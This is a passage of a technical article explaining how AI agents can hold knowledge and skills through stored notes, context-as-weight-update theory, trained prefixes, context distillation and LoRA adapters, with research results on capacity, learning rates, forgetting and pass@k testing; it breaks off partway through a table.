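A company can test whether stored text is enough by having an expert write the notes, including worked examples, and running the agent with them. If the agent succeeds, text is enough, and the remaining problem is getting notes of that quality routinely. If the agent can state the rule when asked but keeps breaking it, longer notes are unlikely to help, and training is more promising. Training also makes more sense when the expert can recognise good work but can't explain what makes it good.

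### Context as a temporary change of weights

The contrast between influencing an average and changing a transformation is less sharp than it looks. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that reading a context has exactly the same effect on a block's output as a small change to the block's weights.

Let a(x) be the attention layer's output for the current token x without any context, and a(C,x) its output when context C comes first. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W. The context therefore replaces W a(x) with W a(C,x). To get the same result without the context, we need a matrix D such that

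(W + D) a(x) = W a(C,x)

Subtracting W a(x) from both sides gives

D a(x) = W [a(C,x) − a(x)]

and this matrix satisfies the equation:

D = W [a(C,x) − a(x)] a(x)ᵀ / |a(x)|²

Here a(x)ᵀ is the vector a(x) written as a row, and |a(x)|² is the sum of its squared entries. When we multiply D by a(x), the product a(x)ᵀa(x) equals |a(x)|² and cancels the denominator, which leaves the right-hand side. The formula works for any context, as long as a(x) isn't zero. Because D is a column multiplied by a row, it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

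An invented example with two-number vectors shows how it works:

```
W = [2 0]     a(x) = [1]     a(C,x) = [1]     D = [0 0]
    [0 1]            [0]              [1]         [1 0]
```

W turns a(x) into (2, 0) without the context and a(C,x) into (2, 1) with it. After D is added to W, the result for a(x) is also (2, 1), without the context.

But this D works only for this input. Suppose another token y gives (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The context should again change the result to (2, 1), but W + D turns (0, 1) into (0, 1), just as W alone would. Token y needs a different matrix in place of D, with a 2 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere.

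The model never computes or stores any of these matrices. They describe the effect of the context on one token at a time, and D changes with every new input, so saving one of them would not preserve the memory of a user as a trained adapter might.

Dherin and colleagues checked the mathematics on a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to every position in the text, each of which requires its own D, and to later blocks and the normalisation steps that real transformers use.

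The result shows that text and a change of weights can have identical effects within a forward pass (one run of the model over its input), so the contrast between "only text" and "a real change in the weights" is a poor guide to what a system can do. It doesn't settle the dispute about skills, though. The formula holds for every context, including nonsense, and even for a network with random weights, so it doesn't show that the model has learned anything useful. The formula gives an equivalent change of weights for each context and input, but it doesn't show that every change of weights has an equivalent text.

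An approximate version of D can be stored. Dherin and colleagues calculated the exact matrix for each of up to 100 sample inputs, then found the single matrix that came closest to reproducing all their effects. With few samples, this "thought patch" worked for little beyond those samples, but with more it also worked well on new inputs. They tested it only on regression problems with a one-layer transformer. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) develops the same approach for written instructions, using batches of completions to make the patch more stable.

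*Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) turns a trained weight update into "steering prompts", which achieve nearly the same accuracy without changing the weights. However, these prompts are vectors added to the network's internal outputs, not sentences.

### Trained prefixes that no one could write

For every token of text, an attention layer computes a key vector, which determines how much later tokens attend to that token, and a value vector, which contains the information they take from it. The software stores these vectors in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In an ordinary chat, every entry in the cache comes from running actual text through the model's weights.

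Prefix tuning adds a few extra keys and values at every layer and trains them directly rather than computing them from text, while the model's weights stay fixed. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) used this older technique to teach reasoning. They trained a prefix for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on worked solutions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 41.9% with the prefix, higher than with either a LoRA adapter or full fine-tuning on the same material. On school mathematics, with another small model, a prefix needed 59% less training data than LoRA to reach 50% accuracy.

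The prefix did not help on the AIME mathematics competition, where the model stayed at its original score of about 13%. Fine-tuning lowered the score to about 10%. The researchers suspect that they had cut the training solutions too short for problems this hard.

Their theory explains how a prefix can do something that an adapter can't. The output of an attention layer is a weighted average of value vectors, so it can't point in a direction that none of those vectors covers. A LoRA adapter on the value matrix changes the values only by acting on the input tokens. If every input token is a multiple of the same vector, the adapter can add only one new direction, whatever its rank. A prefix with two trained values can add two. More generally, ignoring cases where there is no room left for new directions, the prefix can reach more of them when

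m > min(t, r)

where m is the number of prefix vectors, t is the number of independent directions in the input, and r is the adapter's rank. If the inequality points the other way, LoRA can reach more. For a long, varied input, an adapter of rank 64 has the advantage over a prefix of 16 vectors.

This result is compatible with the 2023 proof by Wang and colleagues, in which LoRA succeeds and prompts fail, because the two papers place the adapter in different parts of the block. Gupta and colleagues put it in the attention layer, in both theory and experiments, while Wang and colleagues put it in the feed-forward network. Neither LoRA nor a trained prefix is better at everything. In a single block, a trained prefix would also fail on the pair of examples in the 2023 proof, because both end in the same token, which would get the same vector from the prefix each time.

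*ReasonCACHE* shows that a model can gain a new skill without new weights, if "weights" means the numbers in the original model file. But it gives little support to the idea that ordinary memory could do the same. A prefix is trained on many examples, and its vectors can take values that no input text would produce, so a user can't type one into ChatGPT or save it as a note. It may therefore be more useful to distinguish text that a person or an agent can write from numbers that only training can find, wherever the software stores them.

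Berthon and colleagues propose a hybrid in which training creates vectors for a new "word" that stands for one skill. The word can then appear in a prompt next to ordinary ones. In their tests, the model could combine two such words that they had trained separately. They note that methods of this kind work only if the new task isn't too different from what the model learned in its original training.

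### Turning text into weights or a trained cache

If someone already has good notes, there is a way to move them out of the context. Context distillation uses two copies of the same model. The teacher reads the notes and answers questions, and the student learns to give the same answers without the notes. For notes c, a question x and an answer y, training minimises

KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) )

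where p is the teacher's probability for each answer, p′ is the student's, and KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would do exactly what the original model does with the notes in front of it. The method's target is therefore the ability that the text already provides, which the student can then use without rereading the text.

Training the model on the notes themselves works badly. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* with short passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. They trained a LoRA adapter on material about a passage, then asked questions without showing the passage. Their method, SEAL, has the model write its own training material, mostly statements that follow from the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when training on that material leads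 to more correct answers.

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage plus the model's own statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage plus statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, although the model could understand such passages when they were in its context. SEAL also has drawbacks that a text file doesn't. When the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages got gradually worse. Evaluating each set of training material during the reinforcement learning took 30 to 45 seconds.

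Another SEAL experiment is a rare direct comparison of reading examples with training on them. A very small model had to infer the rule behind abstract grid puzzles. With the examples in its context, it solved none of the test puzzles. After it chose variations of the same examples and trained on them, it succeeded in 72.5% of attempts. But there were only eight test puzzles, all chosen because the model could solve them after some form of training. A stronger model might also have solved them by reading the examples.

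Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, store the notes in a trained key-value cache instead of an adapter. They first trained the cache to predict the document's text. It memorised the document perfectly but made the model worse at answering varied questions about it. They then had the model quiz itself about the document and trained the cache on those conversations using context distillation. The resulting "cartridge" matched the accuracy of reading the full text, used 38.6 times less memory, and let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The method also worked on a text too long for the model to read. A model with a 128,000-token limit learned to translate Kalamang, a language with few written sources, from a 484,000-token textbook, and did better than when it read only the part of the book that fitted in its context. A cartridge also outperformed a LoRA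 adapter trained for the same purpose.

Training a separate cache or adapter for every document is slow. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a document once and outputs a LoRA adapter in under a second. On SQuAD, a small model with the adapter but without the passage reached 82.5% of the score it got when it could read the passage. Finding one fact in a 128,000-token text took over 12 gigabytes of extra memory when the model read the text, and less than 50 megabytes when it used the adapter.

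By October 2026 the approach worked on a much larger model. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) generated adapters for a 284-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek V4 from documents of up to 4,096 tokens. The share of tokens the model predicted correctly, given the correct preceding text, rose from 63.4% to 84.9%. This measures how much of the wording got into the adapter. Given the results with the first cartridges, it may not be a good guide to how well the model can answer questions. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) tested question answering and found that the model did clearly better with a generated adapter than with neither adapter nor document, but worse than when it could read the document.

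An adapter may even work better than text for skill files. Devine and colleagues describe LatentSkill, a system that turned agents' skill files into adapters for a model with 8 billion parameters. The model performed better with these adapters than with the same files in its context. This may be because small models follow long instructions unreliably, in which case a larger model would gain less.

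Conversion therefore saves context, memory and time, usually at some cost in accuracy. It also gives up much of what makes notes convenient. Nobody can find and correct the line about the baker's oven inside an adapter, and an adapter normally fits only the model it was made for. (The hypernetwork behind *Internalizer* can move to a new model with a little retraining, but it still has to generate new adapters.)

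Keeping the original notes avoids the worst of these problems. *vSFT* (2026) points out that when a hypernetwork generates the adapter from text, people can store and edit that text and convert it only when needed. Converting the baker's six lines would save almost nothing because they are so short. A company whose staff ask thousands of questions a day about the same code or contracts would gain far more from converting them.

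## Training a LoRA adapter to hold facts or skills

If a company's agent still fails when it has good notes, the company can train an adapter for it. The basic procedure is short, but the company has to choose what to train on, which parts of the model to adapt, how large to make the adapter, and how quickly to update it. A poor choice can make the method look useless, or produce an adapter that memorizes its training examples but fails on new ones.

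### Two thin matrices

Most of a language model's weights belong to large grids of numbers called matrices, and the model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by them. Full fine-tuning can change every number in such a matrix, W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W alone and adding the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the adapter's effect. Training changes only A and B. At rank 8 the count is:

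```
A:   8 × 4,096     =     32,768
B:   4,096 × 8     =     32,768
A and B together   =     65,536
W:   4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
```

The adapter therefore trains 0.39% as many numbers as full fine-tuning would, but it can make only a limited kind of change. A reduces each input of 4,096 numbers to eight, and B builds the whole correction from those eight. Hu and colleagues guessed that the changes a model needs for a new task are usually simple enough to make this way.

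A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapter at first has no effect on the model. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the adjustment to each is proportional to the other.

In the earlier example with two-number vectors, W turned (1, 0) into (2, 0), and reading a context changed the result to (2, 1). A rank-1 adapter can learn to produce (2, 1) without the context. The table uses a learning rate of 0.5 and α/r = 1.

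| Step | A | B | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1.125, 0) | (0, 0.75) | (2, 0.84) |
| 3 | (1.184, 0) | (0, 0.838) | (2, 0.99) |

A doesn't change in the first training step because B is still zero. The matrix that reproduced the context's effect differed for every token, but the finished adapter is a stored file that applies to every later input.

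### A training run in order

1. Someone collects the material. Supervised fine-tuning needs prompts with good answers. Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to score the model's attempts.
2. They choose which of the model's matrices to adapt and at what rank, and the software creates an A and a B for each.
3. The software runs the model on a small batch of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, it calculates the loss, which is −log(p) averaged over the tokens of the correct answers, where p is the probability the model gave each token. It then works out how changing each number in A and B would affect the loss.
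4. It changes A and B slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the change. The software repeats the last two steps hundreds or thousands of times.
5. The trainer tests the adapted model against the original on new examples, with an empty context.
6. The adapter can stay a separate file, or the software can add (α/r)BA to W once and for all. A merged model runs as fast as the original, and subtracting the same product undoes the merge.

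Hu and colleagues cut the file for a customised GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using LoRA with rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of attention matrix. A hundred customised versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. LoRA also cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

Computing time falls by less. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications to run the model forward, N² to pass the error back, and N² to work out the changes to W. LoRA replaces the last N² with 6Nr. For the matrix above, LoRA needs 33.8 million multiplications, 67% of the 50.3 million that full fine-tuning needs.

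### Layers, learning rate and batch size

The most useful evidence on settings comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, published by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama and Qwen models on two public datasets, one for instruction following and one for reasoning, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates for each condition so that a poorly chosen rate wouldn't put either method at a disadvantage. High-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind as they learned less from each further example. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

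Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, for simplicity, and many later projects copied them, but this turns out to be a poor default. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter on the attention layers with 250 million trainable numbers did worse than one on the feed-forward networks (also called MLP layers) with 240 million. Adapting both was no better than adapting the feed-forward networks alone. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that LoRA behaves like full fine-tuning only when it covers the layers that hold most of the model's weights, which are the feed-forward ones. Gupta and colleagues found that a trained prefix did better than LoRA on graduate-level science questions, but their LoRA adapters were in the attention layers, which weakens this result as evidence for prefixes.

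According to *LoRA Primer*, Thinking Machines Lab's guide to its training service, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, a factor of 15 seemed to work better, because B, one of the adapter's two matrices, has to grow from zero. Nobody at the company could explain the factor of ten, and their best derivation predicts 64 for a model whose internal vectors have 4,096 numbers. People who switch from full fine-tuning often keep their old learning rate and conclude that LoRA works badly, according to the guide.

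A later experiment, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), shows how easily a poorly chosen learning rate can distort a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The task was to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. With learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. But both preset rates were four times too high, which lowered LoRA's score on the validation examples by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. The best rates for the two methods again differed by a factor of ten.

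However, the factor of ten applies to the usual LoRA setup. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives how the best learning rate depends on the starting values, α and the rank, and identifies one configuration in which LoRA and full fine-tuning share the same best rate. Tuning the learning rate also seems to matter more than which of LoRA's proposed improvements is used. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that these variants and plain LoRA performed about equally well once each had a suitable learning rate.

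LoRA can also do worse than full fine-tuning when the batch size, the number of examples that contribute to each adjustment, is large. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind as the batches grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to the product BA being harder to optimise than W itself. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the gap mostly matters to people who want large batches so that training finishes sooner.

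### How much there is to learn

Whether an adapter is big enough depends on how much information the training supplies, and reinforcement learning supplies surprisingly little. In the usual methods, the model writes a long attempt at a problem and gets a single score. If the score only records right or wrong, it carries at most one bit. Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each:

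10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

That is 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable numbers, more than nine for every bit. In the experiments, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on these problems. The company also found that different ranks performed similarly on a larger and harder set of mathematics problems, where adapted models began to check their own work and backtrack. Researchers have since developed a method called TinyLoRA, which trains far fewer numbers than a rank-1 adapter.

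The true amount of information is usually lower than the estimate. An attempt with a 50% chance of success gives one bit, one with a 90% chance gives 0.47 bits, and one that always fails gives none. So a model that never solves a type of problem can't learn it from right-or-wrong scores alone. The estimate also doesn't cover methods that learn from more than the final score.

Supervised fine-tuning supplies far more information, because the model learns to imitate every token of every answer. The primer's rough rule is to have at least one trainable number for each token in the training answers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the limit at 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable number. A rank-16 adapter on all the main matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million trainable numbers, enough to hold about 10 megabytes of data that can't be compressed further. A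 4,000-token ChatGPT profile would take up a tiny fraction of that.

In the same study, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as reinforcement learning did at equal accuracy. It also stored most of the content of secrets planted in the training material, while reinforcement learning stored none. A company that wants an adapter to hold its product codes should therefore train it on examples containing them. Rewarding good answers won't add the codes unless the model already tends to produce them.

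### Phone numbers and research papers

Even if an adapter has room for 10 megabytes, a given training run may not fill it, and the model may not be able to use what is stored. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested storage with a phone book of invented names and numbers, which no model could have learned in its original training. They counted an answer as correct only if every character was right. They also used false statements such as "Paris is in Italy" to test whether an adapter could override what the model had already learned.

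At each rank, recall stayed high until the book reached a certain size, then fell sharply. Adapters with higher ranks could store longer books, but capacity did not grow in proportion to rank. The amount stored per trainable parameter peaked at low ranks, around 4.

The adapters must be able to hold more than these limits suggest. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so a thousand of them take up only about 4 kilobytes. Every run was also the same length, 1,500 steps with eight examples each. If an entry takes 25 to 30 tokens, each number came up in training more than 300 times for a 1,000-token book but fewer than 20 times for a 20,000-token one. Part of the apparent limit may therefore come from too little training. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained until the loss levelled off, and a rank-64 adapter on a single layer of Qwen3-8B then recalled every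 number in books of up to about 3,200 entries.

Back and colleagues also tested adapters on material closer to what a company would store, the introductions of 15 recent research papers. They trained the adapters on different versions of the same content, then asked 30 questions about each introduction. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 10.

| Training material | Average tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
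|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 947 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 40 questions and answers | 1,401 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Original text, questions and answers | 1,841 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Summaries, questions and answers | 2,995 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| All of these plus rewritten versions | 4,088 | 6.8 | 5.6 |

Training on questions and answers worked much better than training on the original text, especially for Llama. The test somewhat favours this format because it also consists of questions, and 40 training questions about a page or two of text probably cover much of the same material as the 30 test questions. But summaries and rewritten versions also beat the original on their own. Zweiger and colleagues had found the same with short passages. The baker's adapter should therefore train on questions such as "What should I set my dial to for 230 °C?" with the answer 210, as well as on the line saying that her oven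 runs hot. It is also worth paying for a stronger model to write the questions, because adapters did better with questions written by GPT-4.1 than with questions written by the small models themselves.

### One adapter or many

Because small adapters store more per trainable weight, one option is to divide a large body of material among several of them. Back and colleagues tried this with a 64,000-token phone book. Eight rank-4 adapters, each trained on an eighth of the book, recalled far more than one rank-32 adapter trained on all of it, although the total number of trainable weights was the same. If each small adapter was trained for its own 1,500 steps, as the published settings suggest, the eight together also received eight times as many training steps, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of splitting.

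It also assumed that the system always selected the right adapter. When the researchers trained a separate adapter for each of the 15 research papers and used a standard text search to choose among them, the results were worse than with a single adapter for all 15. If a search retrieves the wrong passage, the model may be able to detect the mismatch from the text, but the wrong adapter gives it no text to check. Three other methods of choosing adapters, tested on longer documents, didn't reliably do better.

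Merging the three most likely adapters brought the score back to about that of the single adapter, as long as the merging method handled conflicting changes. But even when the researchers chose exactly the right adapters for a question, the score fell with each adapter they added to the merge, from one up to five.

Tests on long documents show how much an adapter misses compared with reading the text. NarrativeQA has questions about books and film scripts, and answers are scored by their overlap with a reference answer. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories, and random guessing would get 25% of them right.

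| What the model had | NarrativeQA, Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | NarrativeQA, Qwen3-8B | QuALITY, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.1 | 32.0 | 16.4 | 26.1 |
| One adapter | 27.1 | 42.4 | 25.8 | 44.1 |
| The text in context | 33.8 | 70.2 | 35.2 | 72.9 |
| One adapter and the text | 35.4 | 64.1 | 32.3 | 67.5 |
| Three merged adapters and the text | 38.8 | 69.2 | 37.2 | 76.3 |

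On QuALITY, a single adapter gave Llama about a quarter of the benefit of reading the text, and Qwen less than two fifths. When the models already had the text, adding the adapter lowered both scores by more than five points. Back and colleagues conclude that adapters work best in combination with text. With merged adapters, the combination beat the text alone in three of four comparisons and did slightly worse in the fourth. Using the adapters without the text saved time over 30 questions about the same document.

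### Word-for-word recall

For a password, a product code or a clause in a contract, a nearly correct answer is useless. Xu and colleagues studied this kind of memory by training adapters to reproduce phone numbers and long passages, some of them made up of random tokens. They found that the drop in loss from training follows a simple formula, which they call the parametric memory law:

ΔL = C × rᵃ / ℓᵇ + d

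ΔL is the drop in loss, r is the rank, ℓ is the number of tokens to memorise, and C, a, b and d are positive constants. The loss drops more when the rank is higher and less when the text is longer. Each doubling of the rank multiplies the first term by 2ᵃ. The formula explained at least 98% of the variation in every setting tested.

The law is less useful for planning than it seems. Its constants depend on the model and the material, so a company would have to fit them to its own trial runs. Xu and colleagues also left out runs in which the loss had fallen below 0.69, so the law describes only adapters that have not yet learned the material well. They tested only models with 8 billion parameters.

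A low average loss doesn't mean that the model can recite the text, either. Imagine an answer of 100 tokens in which the model gives 99 of the correct tokens a probability of 0.999 and the other one 0.3, with a wrong token at 0.6. The average loss is only 0.013. But a model that always picks the likeliest token will go wrong at that position, and everything after it then follows from a mistake. The correct token is certain to win once its probability exceeds 0.5, because no rival can then be higher. That corresponds to a loss of −log(0.5), or 0.69, on that token. (A token below 0.5 can still win if its rivals are weaker.)

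Xu and colleagues found that the failures cluster at a few positions, some of which stayed below 0.5 even at higher ranks. They therefore focused the training on tokens that had not yet passed the threshold. At rank 16, a version of this method raised average accuracy on the phone books from 37.8% to 70.7% for Llama and from 84.8% to 86.5% for Qwen. Anyone training an adapter to store exact strings should test whether it reproduces each string in full, even if the loss is low.

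### Remembering answers without learning the rule

The same researchers ran a small experiment that separates facts from skills. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 examples of the rule 3x + 5y + 7, with x and y between 1 and 30. They then tested it on 100 pairs from the training examples and 100 new pairs.

| Rank | Seen pairs, ordinary training | New pairs, ordinary training | Seen pairs, revised training | New pairs, revised training |
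|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 19% | 95% | 34% |
| 2 | 100% | 38% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 99% | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| 8 | 100% | 39% | 99% | 49% |
| 16 | 100% | 41% | 100% | 54% |

With ordinary training, the adapter learned nearly all the answers it saw when its rank was 2 or higher, but it didn't get even half of the new ones right at any rank. Raising the rank above 4 didn't help. The revised training, which concentrates on tokens the model hasn't yet mastered, added 7 to 15 points on new pairs, but the adapter still got almost half of them wrong.

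Someone could write this rule in one line of notes, and a model that can do simple arithmetic could then apply it to any pair. The study didn't try that, and it covered only one task with one fairly small model. Examples that showed the working might also have taught the rule better. Still, the adapter changed the weights and the model scored almost perfectly on its training examples, but it mostly lacked the skill they were meant to teach. A test for a new skill therefore has to use cases that weren't in the training material.

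### What the model loses

Training can also damage abilities the model already had. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), whose first author later co-founded Engram, was for some time the standard account of this. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or smaller sets of questions and answers. The table gives the best scores on tests of writing short programs and solving school mathematics problems.

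| Training material | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions, 73 million tokens | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions, 103 million tokens | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Lower ranks did worse on the programming questions, scoring 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. But LoRA preserved more of the model's general ability. After extended training on those questions, the model averaged 50.9% on three tests of common sense and science with a rank-64 adapter and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, though, a model with a rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as a fully fine-tuned one.

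Later work has narrowed the claim that LoRA learns less. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on very large collections of text, which it attributes to the adapter's limited capacity, but it found no disadvantage at a sufficient rank on the smaller collections most companies would use. Capacity doesn't explain all of the 2024 results, though. By the primer's rule, a rank-64 adapter with roughly 160 million trainable numbers should have been large enough for 73 million tokens of programming questions, yet it was still eight points behind. Thinking Machines Lab measured loss in its supervised experiments, while Biderman and colleagues counted working programs, and a small difference in loss may accompany a larger difference in the number of working programs.

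The claim that LoRA forgets less also has exceptions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared models that had learned a task equally well with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Each of a model's weight matrices can be broken down into directions, each with a strength that measures how much it contributes. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions, while LoRA added strong new ones, called intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the originals. These were rarer at very high ranks and absent from a model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048.

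Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether the intruders cause forgetting by weakening them after training. In one model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.1%. Weakening neighbouring directions that came from the original model made forgetting worse. The intruders therefore seem to cause forgetting while adding little to the new skill. High learning rates produced more intruders, and at the highest rates LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Choosing a learning rate only for the best score on the new task may therefore harm the model's other abilities.

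The damage builds up when training continues from one task to the next. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting another. The model lost its earlier abilities faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at low ranks. RoBERTa is far smaller than a modern assistant, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But an assistant that merged a new adapter every night would be trained by the same procedure.

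Adding many facts in a single run is also risky. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) describes adding between one and 3,000 unfamiliar facts to Llama 3.1. As the amount of new material grew, the model did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether it repeats common misconceptions. To limit the harm, the researchers tried mixing in paraphrases of the new facts, or facts the model already knew. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) instead penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier abilities. This reduced forgetting by about four percentage points compared with plain LoRA, but the model learned somewhat less.

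Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate instead of combining them. That avoids the accumulated damage but brings back the problem of choosing the right adapter for each question. Back and colleagues lost more from this problem than they gained from dividing up the papers. A company that adds new material every month could instead keep all the source text and train one new adapter on all of it, starting from the original model each time. This takes more computing time, but the stored text stays easy to correct.

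## Telling a skill that training added from one the model already had

Suppose a company trains an adapter, tests it on questions that weren't in the training material, and sees the score rise from 2% to 80%. Training may have taught the model a new skill, or it may have made the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Bringing out an existing ability (elicitation) often takes little work, because a better prompt or a few examples may be enough. Teaching a missing ability usually takes more training material or a stronger model to learn from.

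### Repeated sampling

Because of the randomness in a model's answers, researchers look for latent ability by having it attempt the same problem many times. They call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, chance of succeeding at least once in 256 independent attempts. The table compares this model with a trained model that succeeds 80% of the time.

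| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 8 | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

With 256 attempts, the two models are nearly equal, so the training mostly made an existing ability reliable. (The randomness has to stay switched on. A model that always picks the likeliest token would give the same answer 256 times.)

Reliability can still amount to a new capability, because what a system can do depends on how many attempts it gets. If the task is to write a program that passes automatic tests, the company could skip the training and let the original model keep trying until it passes, which would take about 50 attempts on average. Without an automatic check, someone would have to find the one good answer among 49 bad ones, so the system would be useless for the task without the adapter.

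The formula works for one problem at a time and fails badly on averages. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small base model, one with no further training, on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. It got 10.3% right on a single attempt. Putting p = 0.103 into the formula predicts that 256 attempts would solve practically everything, but they solved 61.6%. The model often succeeded on some problems and almost never on others. Researchers therefore calculate pass@k separately for each problem and then average. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate is

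pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong.

### Zero successes and lucky ones

A model that fails every time may still have the ability. If p, its chance of success on each attempt, were 0.3%, it would fail all of 1,000 attempts about 5% of the time, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. So 1,000 failures show, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about 0.3%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 attempts at each problem. Testing more problems lowers the limit only on the average success rate across them. A thousand failures on each of 50 problems put that average below about 0.006%, but the model might still solve any one of them 0.3% of the time.

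Guessing causes the opposite error. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. AIME answers are harder to guess because they are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but 256 random guesses would still include the right one 23% of the time. A model that can rule out implausible numbers would do better than that without solving the problem.

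Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read a base model's working to check whether its correct answers were lucky guesses. They found valid reasoning behind at least one correct answer to 24 of the 25 school maths problems that the model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They also found valid reasoning for five of the six hardest AIME problems it solved. In addition, they used programming problems, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

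### Thirteen trained numbers

Another way to look for an existing ability is to train as little as possible. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, wanted to know how small an adapter could get and still teach a model to reason. Ordinary LoRA can't get very small, since even a rank-1 adapter has millions of trainable numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the directions and strengths into which each weight matrix can be broken down. It keeps the two strongest directions and trains only a way of remixing them:

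W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the directions and strengths from the original matrix. The P's are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the v's, and many of the model's matrices can share the same v's. With enough sharing, the whole adapter comes to 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, which is the size of the phrase "check the answer carefully" in plain text.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

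| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
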